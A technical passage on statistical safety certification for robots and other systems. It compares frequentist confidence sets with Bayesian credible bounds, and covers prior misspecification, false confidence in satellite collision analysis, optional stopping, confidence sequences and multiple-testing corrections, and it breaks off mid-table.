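
### What a 3% risk can hide

Two companies each have 100 sites and a certified violation risk of exactly 3%. The first flies drones, and the weather at each site changes daily. The second runs warehouses, where the risk depends on a floor that stays the same for years. Each company should expect about 1,095 site-days with a violation per year. At the first, every site has about 11 of them. At the second, about three warehouses have a violation every day and the others never do.

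The certificates are identical because the violation risk applies to one draw from the population, regardless of how often a site draws again. The 97% does not protect a person who works next to the stairwell in one of the three bad warehouses. The second company should therefore use the certificate to judge how many of its sites need attention, and test each site after installation to find them. If the first company's sites share the same weather, their bad days fall on the same dates, and the whole fleet is in danger at once.

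A bad site may also be slightly or extremely bad, since a failure probability of 0.31% violates the bound of 0.3% just as one of 100% does. Averaged over all sites, the chance that a run fails could be as high as

0.97 · 0.3% + 0.03 · 100% ≈ 3.3%,

which is eleven times the ε in the certificate. The bad sites may also have something in common. If a tenth of the warehouses have polished floors, a population risk of 3% is compatible with a risk of 30% among them.

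Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues discuss an alternative that addresses severity. It bounds the probability that a single run in a new environment fails, taken over the random draw of both the environment and the run. They recommend it where one failure is unacceptable, as in medical decisions. They prefer the task-level bound for a robot that will work in one place for a long time, where occasional failures are acceptable.

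The single-run bound needs independent pairs of an environment and a run, so each environment can contribute only one run. A thousand clean runs in a thousand randomly chosen warehouses would show, at 95% confidence, that the robot's first run in an untested warehouse has at most a 0.299% chance of failure. The robot could then be certain to fail in at most 0.299% of warehouses, and could have a failure probability of 10% or more in at most 2.99%. However, it takes more than one run per warehouse to distinguish a population in which the robot fails in 0.299% of runs at every warehouse from one in which it always fails at 1 warehouse in 334.

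### When the distribution is a posterior

The scenario proof does not depend on what the distribution describes, so the theorem also applies to a posterior over θ computed from one robot's log. Suppose a computer draws N models from this posterior and f(θ) ≤ ε in all of them. The share ν is then the posterior probability that f(θ) exceeds ε for this robot, instead of a share of environments, so ε is a credible bound. The confidence 1 − β covers only the randomness of the computer's draws, the third source of confidence distinguished earlier.

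In the running example, with a uniform prior and a thousand clean runs, the exact 95% credible bound on p is 0.2988%. If the computer instead draws 100 values of p from the posterior and reports the highest, it typically reports about 0.5%. With 95% confidence over the draws, the posterior probability that p exceeds the reported value is at most 2.95%. If the computer draws 100,000 values, discards the 4,880 highest and reports the highest that remains, it gets about 0.301%, which is a 95% credible bound with at least 95% confidence over the draws. A few more seconds of computing would bring that figure closer to 0.2988%.

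For the drone, each extra day in the sample is a new observation of the valley, so a smaller β reflects more knowledge of the valley. But an engineer can make β one in a billion for the single robot overnight without learning anything about the robot. A report that gives "99.9999999% confidence" on that basis has the arithmetic right, but a reader could easily mistake this for confidence in the robot. The number that matters to the deployer is ν, which is only as reliable as the prior it is based on.

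## What happens when the prior is wrong

The engineer's 95% credible bound of 0.299% after a thousand clean runs depended on her uniform prior. Other priors give very different bounds from the same log.

| Prior for the failure probability p | What it assumes | 95% credible bound |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), the uniform prior | Every value of p is equally plausible | 0.299% |
| Beta(½, ½), Jeffreys' prior | Values near 0 and near 1 are more plausible | 0.19% |
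| Beta(1, 9999) | Some 10,000 earlier runs without a failure | 0.027% |

Jeffreys' prior is a common default because it gives the same results whether an analyst works with p or a transformation of it, such as the log odds. The third prior makes sense if the same robot has already completed 10,000 clean runs.

Suppose an engineer uses the third prior for a robot whose new software fails in 0.3% of runs. A thousand runs should produce about three failures, which would give her a credible bound of 0.07%. The bound would reach 0.3% only if she saw at least 24 failures, and the chance of that is about 2 in 100 trillion. So her "95%" bound has practically no coverage at this failure rate, although she has applied Bayes' rule correctly.

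Jeffreys' prior can also mislead, though much less. If the true rate is 0.2%, logs are clean 13.5% of the time, and each clean log gives a bound of 0.19%, which is below the true rate.

### When the data outweigh the prior

Bayesians often answer that enough data will correct a bad prior. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this precise. For a single transition that occurs in a share p̂ of n visits, the posterior approaches a normal distribution,

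p | D ≈ Normal( p̂, p̂(1 − p̂)/n ),

and the prior doesn't appear in the formula. In the limit, 95% credible intervals also have 95% coverage. The theorem requires a correct model with a fixed number of unknowns, a true value away from the edge of the permitted range, and a prior density that is continuous and positive around that value.

The effect of a wrong prior can take a very large number of runs to fade. With the Beta(1, 9999) prior and a true rate of 0.3%, the credible bound is too low in about half of all logs of 100,000 runs. With a million runs, its coverage is about 87%.

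Rare failures are a particularly bad case because the posterior becomes approximately normal only once the log contains many failures. If the failure probability p is one in a million, a million runs produce only one failure on average. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, warn against relying on large-sample results of this type when samples are small.

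Rarely visited states cause the same problem even in a long log. In the weighting formula that Gerasimou and Zhao use, the prior for each state is weighed only against the visits to that state. Suppose a warehouse robot lost power in 10 of 100,000 runs and did not fall in any of those 10. With a uniform prior, the posterior mean chance of a fall after a power loss is 1/12. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, it is 1/110. At that rate of power loss, the uniform prior predicts about 8 such falls per million runs, and the Beta(1, 99) prior predicts about 0.9. The 100,000 runs give a fair estimate of how often the robot loses power, but only 10 of them provide evidence about what happens next.

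### Priors that exclude the truth

No amount of data can correct a prior that gives the true value zero probability. If an engineer is certain that p is at most 0.1% and spreads her prior evenly below that limit, she will report a bound just under 0.1% even after 300 failures in 100,000 runs.

A transition missing from the graph has the same effect. If that transition appears in the log, every model in the prior assigns probability zero to the log and Bayes' rule divides by zero, which at least alerts the analyst. If it doesn't appear, she gets no warning, and a confidence set built on the same graph fails too, as with the deleted stairwell transition.

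Dependence between runs also makes both confidence bounds and Bayesian credible bounds unreliable. Suppose the thousand runs took place on ten days, 100 runs a day. On dry days the robot never fails, but one day in ten is wet, and then it fails in 3% of runs. Its average failure rate is 0.3%, and the log is clean 37% of the time. When the log is clean, the confidence bound and the uniform-prior credible bound are both 0.299%, slightly below the true rate. Both bounds are therefore too low 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The engineer has only ten independent observations, one per day, and ten clean days show, at 95% confidence, only that at most 26% of days contain a failure.

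When the states aren't Markov or the runs aren't independent, more data don't help much. The posterior and the confidence set both narrow around whichever model in the wrong family fits the data best on average.

| Fault | Credible bound | Confidence set |
|---|---|---|
| Prior favours the wrong values | Misleading until the data outweigh the prior | Unaffected |
| Prior excludes the true value | Can stay wrong however long the log | Unaffected |
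| Graph omits a real transition | Can fail | Can fail |
| Runs are dependent or states are not Markov | Can fail | Can fail |

Bayesian guarantees for physical machines rest on the same kind of assumption. Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*, design a safety filter for systems whose stored energy must be learned from data. They allow one error probability for the energy and another for the motion, and guarantee safety with probability at least 1 minus the sum of the two. Their proof assumes that the true energy function belongs to the family the posterior covers.

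### Satellites that look safer when tracking gets worse

A prior that looks neutral can also mislead. *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) examines close approaches between satellites, or conjunctions. Operators compute the probability of a collision from noisy tracking data and usually move the satellite if that probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. Poorer data can lower the probability and make a dangerous approach look safe.

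Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, explain the effect with a simplified two-dimensional case. The satellites collide if their true miss distance is less than R, their combined radius. Trackers measure the two coordinates of the relative position, each with a normal error of standard deviation σ. With a flat prior over the plane, the posterior is a bell-shaped hill centred on the measured position, and the collision probability is the share of the hill's volume inside a circle of radius R. As σ grows, the hill gets wider and flatter, so less of it lies inside the circle.

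They also give a frequentist alternative, the confidence distribution, which assigns a confidence to each range of distances in such a way that its intervals have the right coverage. The confidence in a collision is the chance of measuring a distance larger than the observed one if the true distance were exactly R. For R = 2 and a measured distance of 5, their formulas give:

| Measurement error σ | Bayesian collision probability | Frequentist confidence in a collision |
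|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 5.0% | 22% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 88% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 99.9% |

The Bayesian probability first rises and then falls, while the frequentist confidence keeps rising, because noisy data can't rule out a collision. The largest Bayesian value that any measurement can produce is the one for a measured distance of zero:

1 − exp( −R²/(2σ²) ).

Once σ exceeds about 71 times R, this is below 1 in 10,000. The operator then never moves the satellite, whatever the trackers measure.

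Cunen and colleagues simulated 100,000 measurements at each of several noise levels σ, with a true distance of 1.99, just short enough for a collision. The Bayesian method assigned increasing confidence to a miss as the noise increased. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of the simulations.

Balch and colleagues prove that something similar can happen with any posterior that has a bounded density. In Carmichael and Williams's version, for any true θ, any error level and any frequency below 100%, there is a set A that doesn't contain θ but gets a posterior probability of at least 1 minus the error level at least that often in repeated data sets. Balch and colleagues call this false confidence.

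The proof uses a very small neighbourhood around the true value of θ. Because the density is bounded, this neighbourhood receives little probability, and the false statement that θ lies outside it receives almost all. In the running example with a uniform prior, suppose p is exactly 0.1%. The posterior density never exceeds 1,001, so the interval from 0.0995% to 0.1005% has a probability of at most about 1%. Whatever the log contains, the posterior therefore assigns at least about 99% probability to the false claim that p lies outside that interval.

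That claim is harmless because nobody would base a decision on it. The satellite case matters because operators do act on "the satellites will miss." Carmichael and Williams found that the more extreme cases involve a non-linear function of several unknowns. In one of their examples, the unknown is a product whose true value is 10, and each factor is observed once. In practically every data set, the posterior puts less than half of its probability between 4 and 16.

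The failure probability f(θ) is also usually a non-linear function of several unknowns. Suppose an accident requires ten independent barriers to fail, and nobody has tested any of them. If an engineer puts a uniform prior on each barrier's failure probability, the probability that f(θ) is below 1% is already 98%, so she comes close to certifying the system without any data. A confidence set would allow each barrier any failure probability from 0 to 1, so it would not certify the system.

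Uniform priors can also make a system look far too dangerous, because priors meant to express ignorance about each transition combine into a strong assumption about the whole system. Suppose a robot passes through 100 states in every run, each with its own unknown chance of a fall, and completes 1,000 runs without falling. Uniform priors on the 100 chances give a posterior-average failure probability of 9.5%, and a probability of more than 99.999% that f(θ) exceeds 5%. Yet if f(θ) really were 5%, 1,000 runs without a fall would be all but impossible.

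### The Bayesian replies

Many Bayesians find nothing wrong with a low collision probability based on poor data. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning* points out that accidental collisions are rare for any given pair of satellites, so a low probability is right for someone who knows almost nothing about the pair. Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare the situation to a large car park. If all we know about two cars is that both are somewhere in it, they are probably not next to each other.

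This reply is sound if the prior describes real traffic. A flat prior over the plane gives 2,001 times as much weight to a miss distance between 1,000 and 1,001 metres as to one below a metre, because the outer ring has a larger area. This suits debris on an unrelated orbit, which is about equally likely to cross any square metre of the plane. By the identity between coverage and posterior probability, the collision probabilities would then be right on average over many pairs. The simulation by Cunen and colleagues instead repeats the measurement on one colliding pair, whereas an operator faces thousands of pairs, nearly all of which will miss.

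Martin, a co-author of the theorem, agrees in *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023) that there is no false confidence if the prior probabilities are real and part of the model. He objects to default priors, which analysts adopt for lack of anything better. Some Bayesians share that worry. In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), Gelman says that such probabilities "tend to be too strong". A uniform prior on the chance that a robot tips over isn't based on anything like a real flow of traffic, so for transition models the reply requires an argument that the prior is realistic.

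The LessWrong commenter also dismisses the proof of the theorem, on the grounds that anyone would have been nearly certain beforehand that a bullet would land outside a small enough circle drawn around the hole it eventually made. Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, concedes that the existence of sets like the region outside that circle is in a sense "obvious", but shows that the problem goes further. For normally distributed data and a flat prior, he proves that it affects, roughly, any false hypothesis that is the complement of a convex set and has the true value on its boundary. "The miss distance is greater than R" is such a complement, because the points within R of the origin form a disc. In his two-dimensional example, where the true distance and the measurement error are both 1, the posterior assigns more than 60% probability to the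 false claim that the distance exceeds 1, whatever the data. Martin chose normal data partly because most practical models behave this way in large samples, so a posterior with the right normal shape can still give false confidence about a curved set.

NASA's practice suggests a third reply. Hejduk and colleagues agree that a low probability from poor data doesn't show that a satellite is safe. But they would still move the satellite only when the evidence of danger is clear, since manoeuvres carry risks and interrupt the mission. They add that operators already accept the risk from debris too small to track, which makes up about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a satellite. This last point is weaker, because an operator can't dodge untracked debris but could dodge a tracked object that has been measured badly.

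They also counted how many more manoeuvres a cautious rule would require, using about 11,000 close approaches to twelve NASA spacecraft. For the approaches with poor data, the usual threshold would have led to 33 manoeuvres one day before the closest approach. Requiring a 95% confidence region for the relative position to exclude a collision would have led to 335. A compromise would have led to 75. It shrinks the assumed measurement error until the collision probability peaks, then uses that peak. In one case this raised the probability from 0.7 in a million to 460 in a million.

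### A range of priors

The compromise considers a range of assumptions and uses the worst one, and statisticians can treat priors the same way. Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model (1996) responds to a problem with single default priors: the answer depends on how finely the analyst divides the map. Suppose the robot has visited a state 100 times and always moved on to the shelf. If the analyst lists 100 possible next states and uses a uniform prior, the posterior mean chance of moving to the stairwell is 1/200. If she lists only "stairwell" and "anywhere else", the same data give 1/102.

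Walley fixes only the strength of the prior, a number s that acts like a number of earlier observations, and allows every way of distributing it over the successors. After k occurrences in n visits, the posterior mean of a transition then ranges

from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

Walley recommended a value of 1 or 2 for s, the weight given to the prior in his imprecise Dirichlet model. If 100 visits to a state have produced no moves to the stairwell, then with s = 2 the probability of moving there lies between 0 and 2/102, however many successors the analyst lists. The range narrows with each visit to the state, so rarely visited states keep wide ranges.

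For the thousand clean runs and s = 1, the worst prior in the set puts all its strength on failure and gives a posterior of Beta(1, 1000). Its 95% credible bound is 0.2991%, exactly equal to the confidence bound from the binomial rule. The two bounds agree for any number of failures, so this Bayesian bound has guaranteed coverage without requiring any one prior to be correct. With s = 2, the bound is 0.47%.

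An analyst can also turn the ranges into an interval MDP, but they don't mean the same thing as intervals from a confidence set. For the slow-driving robot with 500 departures and 100 reversals, s = 2 gives a failure probability between 2.4% and 2.9%, while the certificate from the confidence set was 5.2%. The narrow range reflects how far the choice of prior can move the estimate, and it leaves out most of the uncertainty from seeing only 100 reversals. The linearly updating intervals of Suilen and colleagues also start from a range of priors.

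### Conservative Bayesian inference

Walley's set contains priors of every shape but only one strength, so it cannot represent an engineer's existing good reasons to trust the system. Bishop, Strigini, Povyakalo, Zhao and colleagues developed conservative Bayesian inference for such cases, mainly to assess safety-critical software. The assessor states only the few beliefs she can defend, and a calculation finds which of the priors consistent with them gives the least favourable result.

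Suppose she believes with probability c that p is at most g, a goal the designers worked towards, and she wants to claim that p is at most ε, a weaker requirement. The worst prior has two lumps:

- The probability c sits exactly at g. Any lower value of p would make a clean log more likely and so help her claim.
- The remaining 1 − c sits just above ε. There her claim is false, but the system has the best chance of passing the test anyway.

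After n clean runs, Bayes' rule gives

P( p ≤ ε | D ) ≥ c(1 − g)ⁿ / [ c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − ε)ⁿ ].

For a thousand clean runs, a goal of 0.01% and a claim of 0.299%, the guaranteed probability depends heavily on c:

| Prior belief that p ≤ 0.01% | Guaranteed posterior probability that p ≤ 0.299% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 90% | 99.4% |

The first row matches the factory whose clean logs were right one time in three. The guarantee is lower than one in three because faulty systems just above ε pass the test more often than the factory's faulty systems did. With c = 0, the guarantee is zero however long the log is.

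Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied the approach to self-driving cars. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation had calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it does no worse than American drivers, who had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Solving the formula above for n gives the distance that the conservative approach requires:

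n ≈ ln( 19 · (1 − c)/c ) / (ε − g).

Suppose the goal is a fatality rate a hundred times lower than the human rate. An assessor who is 90% sure that the cars meet it needs 69 million miles without a fatality. One who is 50% sure needs 273 million, nearly the RAND figure, and one who is 10% sure needs 477 million. An assessor who is 95% sure in advance needs no driving at all. The method thus shows how much the prior matters, but not whether the assessor's belief is justified.

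After a single fatality, the worst prior can move the favourable lump of probability from g down to p = 0. The fatality rules out p = 0, so the guarantee drops to zero. To get a useful answer, the assessor must add another belief, such as that no car's p can be below some positive value.

For software, she may instead give some probability to the program having no faults at all. Strigini and Povyakalo worked out what follows if that probability is 50% and the program completes a thousand clean runs. The chance that the next thousand runs all succeed is lowest if a faulty program would have about a 0.09% chance of failing on each run. Even then it is about 83%, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. However many more runs she considers, the chance that all of them succeed is at least 50%. This avoids the limit that Littlewood and Strigini found for ultra-reliable systems, provided that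 she can support the 50% with evidence about how the program was written.

Salako and Zhao later extended the method to cases where the runs may not be independent, using a nuclear power plant's protection system as an example. They found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because when runs are dependent, software may be very likely to pass a long test even if its failure probability is high.

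Conservative inference also applies to transition models. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* uses two methods to compute parameter intervals for an underwater robot. For catastrophic events that the robot should never experience, it uses the worst prior compatible with partial beliefs. For events that recur during a mission, it updates a set of priors with the observed counts.

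## Stopping early, choosing a policy and choosing which systems to certify

The bound of 0.299% after a thousand clean runs assumes that the engineer would have stopped at 1,000 runs regardless of the results. She might instead recompute the 95% bound after every run and stop as soon as it is 0.3% or lower. She would then stop after 998 runs if the robot never failed, but continue to about 1,580 if it failed once, and further failures would extend the testing again. If the robot's true failure rate is just above 0.3%, any certificate that the rate is 0.3% or lower is false.

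| Failures she tolerates before giving up | Longest test | Chance of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998 runs | 5.0% |
| 1 | about 1,580 runs | 7.6% |
| 3 | about 2,580 runs | 10.8% |
| 5 | about 3,500 runs | 12.8% |

Each bound has 95% coverage at its own number of runs, but checking several bounds gives the robot several chances to pass by luck. If the tester never gives up, she will eventually issue a false certificate with probability 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm. The gap between the observed share and the true probability is usually about 1/√n, but if testing continues indefinitely, the gap will at some point exceed any fixed multiple of 1/√n. An interval designed for a fixed sample size is only a fixed multiple of 1/√n wide, so it will eventually fail to contain the true probability.

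Stopping once the estimate is precise enough causes the same problem. Budde and colleagues examined a rule that recomputes the Clopper-Pearson interval after every run and stops once the interval is narrow enough. Its coverage drops below the nominal 90% for some values of p, although the interval is exact for a fixed sample size. The interval is narrower when the observed share is close to 0 or 1, so the rule tends to stop when the share happens to be too extreme. One remedy they describe is to use part of δ for a rough first interval for p, then fix the remaining sample size for the worst value in that interval.

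In an MDP, the visit counts are random too, which is why Baheri and Wei discarded visits beyond a preset number. Many learning algorithms also stop at a time that depends on the results, because they simulate until the bounds on the answer are close enough. Kueffner and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that six earlier papers reuse the whole of δ in every round, which invalidates their correctness proofs. The six include 2022 papers by Agarwal and colleagues on long-run average reward and by Suilen and colleagues on anytime learning. The shrinking allowances of Ashok and colleagues avoid the error in theory, but their original code did not divide δ properly. The practical damage may be small, because Hoeffding's inequality is so conservative that Kueffner and colleagues could not find a case where the programs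 based on it fail reliably.

### Bounds that hold at all times

A confidence sequence is a series of sets C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on, one for each number of runs, with

P( p is in Cₙ for every n | p ) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary interval Cₙ contains p with probability 1 − δ only for each n separately. If all the sets contain p at once, the tester can stop at any time and the current set will contain p. A guarantee that holds for every way of stopping must cover all the sets at once, because a malicious tester could stop at the first set that misses p. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, constructed sequences of sets with this guarantee for very general data. In one comparison, their intervals were less than twice as wide as the usual fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude of sample size.

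One construction, which Kueffner and colleagues adapt to MDPs, imagines a gambler who bets against the claim that p equals some value q:

1. She starts with a capital of 1.
2. Before each run she predicts the chance u of a failure, using only earlier runs.
3. After a failure her capital is multiplied by u/q, and after a success by (1 − u)/(1 − q).
4. If p really equals q, the average multiplier is q · u/q + (1 − q) · (1 − u)/(1 − q) = 1, so the game is fair.
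5. By Ville's inequality, her capital in a fair game ever reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20. Ruling out every q against which it has reached 20 therefore gives a 95% confidence sequence.

If the gambler starts from a uniform prior and predicts each run from her current posterior, her predicted chances of success over a thousand clean runs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and their product is 1/1001. The capital against q is (1/1001)/(1 − q)^1000, which exceeds 20 for every q above 0.99%. This bound is more than three times the fixed-sample bound, mainly because the uniform prior puts most of its weight on failure rates far too high to matter. A gambler who starts from a Beta(1, 1000) prior, and so expects about one failure in a thousand runs, gets a bound of 0.37%.

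The prior here affects only the width of the set. In the earlier example, a Beta(1, 9999) prior for a robot that failed in 0.3% of runs destroyed the coverage of the credible bound. With the betting construction, the same mistake would give a wide set with its coverage intact. (Her capital against q is the prior density at q divided by the posterior density, which gives one way to join the two schools.)

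For an MDP, Kueffner and colleagues divide δ among the state-action pairs and run one confidence sequence for each. The guarantee then holds even though the visit counts are random, and no visits need discarding. The warehouse robot's certificate of 5.2% relied on the 500 departures and 100 reversals being fixed in advance. Without that assumption, the betting construction with uniform priors raises the upper limit on q from 23.8% to 27.1% and the limit on r from 17.6% to 23.8%. The certificate rises to 8.1%, but the manager may now read it after any run and decide whether to continue.

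A simpler method is to check an ordinary interval at preset times and give each check its own share of δ. Kueffner and colleagues prove that the schedule matters. If the engineer checks every 1,000 runs and halves the share each time, the upper bound on the failure probability of a robot that never fails stays above 0.069% for ever, because the shares shrink too fast for the extra runs to push it lower. If the shares shrink like 1/i², where i counts the checks, or if the gaps between checks keep doubling, the bound goes to zero.

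Their most efficient method, ValueTest, runs one test on the whole row instead of estimating each probability, because value iteration needs only the average value of the next state. It then finds the worst average among the distributions not yet ruled out. Using a single test avoids dividing the error allowance among the row's successors.

They compared 20 combinations of methods by the number of samples each needed to reach a given precision. A combination scores 1 if it needed as few samples as the best one on every model.

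| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| ValueTest | 1.3 |
| Betting on single transitions with a uniform prior | 1.5 |
| Best method that simulates in rounds (Clopper-Pearson, shares shrinking like 1/i²) | 5.9 |
| Rounds with halved shares and Hoeffding's inequality | 22 |
| Method of Ashok and colleagues, reimplemented | 50 |

The main claim is a fiftyfold saving over the previous state of the art, but the saving over the best method that works in rounds is about 4.5-fold. Much of the remaining difference comes from the older method's schedule, which begins with rounds of 100,000 simulated paths, while the newer versions begin with 100. ValueTest also ran out of time on one model, and its score without that model is 1.1.

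### What the posterior ignores

Suppose two laboratories each report a thousand runs without a failure. One fixed the number of runs beforehand, while the other would have kept testing if the robot had failed. A frequentist gives them different bounds. To a Bayesian this looks absurd, because the robots did exactly the same thing. The decision to stop depends only on the data, so its probability is the same factor for every θ and cancels in Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior, the credible bound is 0.2988% for both laboratories.

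Stopping early does change the coverage for a particular robot. If the engineer in the opening example used credible bounds with a uniform prior, she would stop about one run earlier and issue false certificates just as often, 12.8% of the time if she tolerates five failures. This is consistent with the Bayesian guarantee, which concerns robots drawn from the prior. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) describes this kind of calibration, which holds on average over the prior under any stopping rule, and explains why one would also want it to hold for a whole range of fixed parameter values.

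De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, tested how much the difference matters. They simulated experiments on a fertiliser that may or may not change the height of wheat, and sampled until the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 or the sample reached 25. When they drew the true effects from the prior, the odds were correct, and in experiments that ended with odds of about 10 to 1, the favoured hypothesis was true about ten times in eleven. They then fixed the true height at 130 centimetres with the new fertiliser and 100 with the old. The odds were now slightly wrong with a fixed sample size and much further wrong with early stopping, where they were on average too confident in the experiments that stopped early. They conclude that early stopping makes a Bayesian analysis more sensitive to its prior.

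They also offer a test of whether someone believes her prior. Jeffreys' prior for a coin's chance of heads puts about ten times as much probability within 0.01 of 0 or 1 as between 0.49 and 0.51. Anyone who believes it should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the chance is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 and loses a dollar if it is between 0.49 and 0.51. The Bayesians they asked were all willing to use the prior, but most refused the bet.

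The posterior is unaffected by the stopping rule only if the prior doesn't depend on that rule, and Jeffreys' prior does. Suppose the robot's only failure comes on run 1,001, the last of the test. If the engineer had planned 1,001 runs, the prior is Beta(½, ½) and the credible bound is 0.39%. If she had planned to stop at the first failure, the prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1 − p)) and the bound is 0.30%.

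### A policy tuned on the log

Suppose the engineer runs each of 50 candidate policies 1,000 times and deploys one that had no failures. If every policy's true failure rate is 0.3%, the chance that at least one has no failures in its 1,000 runs is 92%. The certificate that the deployed policy fails in at most 0.299% of runs is then false, although the bound would have had 95% coverage if she had picked the policy beforehand.

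She can fix this by requiring all 50 bounds to hold at once, which allows each one a 0.1% chance of error and raises the bound for a clean log to 0.69%. Or she can test the chosen policy on 1,000 fresh runs, which restores the 0.299% bound but requires more testing. Schnitzer and colleagues use the second method when they certify a policy on environments not used to train it.

A confidence set for the transition model needs neither repair. If the true θ is in the set, the worst case over the set is a valid bound for every policy, so she can search all the policies and keep the one with the lowest bound. An MDP with 50 states and four actions in each has about 10³⁰ policies that always take the same action in the same state, but the error budget only has to cover the 200 rows of transition probabilities. However, if she uses the set to choose a policy, she cannot then certify it with an ordinary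 interval from the same runs.

Bayesians say their bounds need no correction. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) recounts Dawid's 1994 argument that the posterior already conditions on all the data, so it is the same whether someone chose the quantity of interest before or after seeing them. In the example with 50 policies and independent uniform priors, the credible bound for the clean policy is 0.299%, however many others she tried. That bound would hold with its stated probability if the policies' failure rates came from a uniform distribution. But if all of them fail in 0.3% of runs, the bound is too low whenever she finds a clean log, which happens 92% of the time.

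According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), Dawid attributed such failures to a badly specified prior, not to Bayesian updating. Here the prior is badly specified because it treats the 50 failure rates as independent. The other 49 logs contain about 150 failures in 49,000 runs, which is strong evidence about how often policies of this kind fail. A hierarchical prior, which treats the 50 rates as draws from a common distribution and learns that distribution from the data, would pull the estimate for the clean policy up towards 0.3%. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* reports a similar finding by Senn for drug compounds. In his hierarchical model, the posterior for the best-looking compound depends on how many others there were and on their average, but selecting that compound does not change its posterior any further.

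This works only if the analyst has all the logs. *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines selection bias for the winner of a trial as the difference between the posterior mean given only the winner's result and the posterior mean given both that result and the fact that it won. An analyst who has every result already knows which one won, so that fact adds no information.

The same applies to a manufacturer who tests one robot in 20 separate series of 1,000 runs and hands over the log of a clean one. A buyer who treats that log as the only test gets a credible bound of 0.299%. If she knows about the 20 attempts, her data are "at least one clean series in 20", and the same uniform prior gives a bound of 0.47%.

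A mistake in the prior about one action becomes more dangerous when the engineer optimises the policy. Suppose the robot could also take a ramp that nobody has tried, and her prior for a fall there is Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 1%. The tested route has a posterior-average failure probability of 2.6%, so the policy with the lowest average takes the ramp. If the real risk there is 10%, she has picked the more dangerous route. With hundreds of untried actions, minimising the average will tend to select those for which the prior most underestimates the risk. Because there is no data on the ramp, a confidence set includes every fall probability from 0 to 1, so the policy with the best worst case avoids it.

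### Fifty unsafe systems among sixty

A certification body receives 1,000 different systems, of which 10 meet the required bound of 0.3%. The other 990 fail just above that rate. It certifies every system that completes 1,000 runs without a failure. Each unsafe system passes with probability 5%, and the 10 good ones fail so rarely that they practically always pass. The expected result is:

| | Certified | Rejected | Total |
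|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the bound | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unsafe | 50 | 940 | 990 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

About 83% of the certified systems are unsafe, although the 95% confidence stated on each certificate is correct. As in the factory example, the errors are concentrated in the clean logs.

A prior that matches the share of good systems among the candidates gives the right probability directly. Before the test, the odds that a system is good are 10 to 990. A clean log of 1,000 runs is 20 times as likely from a good system as from an unsafe one, so the odds become 200 to 990, a probability of 17%. Reaching 95% takes about 2,510 clean runs. An assessor who starts from even odds would report 95% after only 1,000 clean runs, an error as large as that of the certificates.

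She could estimate the prior from the candidates' results. If all 1,000 were unsafe, about 50 would pass, so 60 passes suggest that about 1% are good. The estimate is rough, because the number of unsafe systems that pass varies by about 7 between batches.

Frequentists have two standard remedies. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, so that the chance of issuing any false certificates is at most 5%. Each system then needs about 3,300 runs without a failure. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false certificates among those issued, which is closer to what a buyer wants to know. For each system, the body computes a p-value, here the chance that a system failing in 0.3% of runs would have as few failures as the one tested. It then finds the largest K such that K systems have p-values of at most K · 5%/1,000, and certifies those K.

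After 1,000 runs, each of the 60 clean logs has a p-value of 5%, above the 0.3% that the procedure allows for K = 60, so it certifies no systems. With about 2,530 clean runs each, the 10 good systems pass.

| Rule | Clean runs needed | Unsafe systems certified, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Separate 95% certificates | 1,000 | 50 |
| Matched prior, 95% posterior probability | 2,510 | 0.5 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 2,530 | 0.5 |
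| Bonferroni at 5% | 3,300 | 0.05 |

The matched prior and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure need almost the same number of runs. Both compare how often unsafe systems pass with the total number of systems that pass, but Benjamini–Hochberg takes the total from the results and needs no prior. Its standard guarantee assumes independent tests, which would be doubtful if all 1,000 systems ran in the same faulty simulator.

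Under the matched prior's rule, a system with one failure can no longer pass, so only the 60 or so systems that had no failures in the first thousand runs need extra testing. They need another 1,510 runs each, roughly 90,000 in total.

A buyer who sees a single certificate can't make any of these corrections. She needs to know how many systems the body tested and how many passed. With a pass rate of 6% and an error rate of 5%, she can conclude from the inequality for clean logs given earlier only that at most 84% of the certificates are false. The true figure here is 83%.

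## Which method gives tighter bounds in experiments

From the log of 410 slow warehouse runs, a confidence set gives a 95% bound of 5.2% on the failure probability, while a posterior with uniform priors gives just over 4%. Almost all of the difference comes from how the two methods combine uncertainty about q (drifting to the edge) and r (tipping over), not from the prior. If we take the same posteriors for q and r, allow each an error of 2.5%, and combine the two upper limits as the confidence set does, the bound is again 5.2%.

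| Calculation | Bound on f(θ) |
|---|---|
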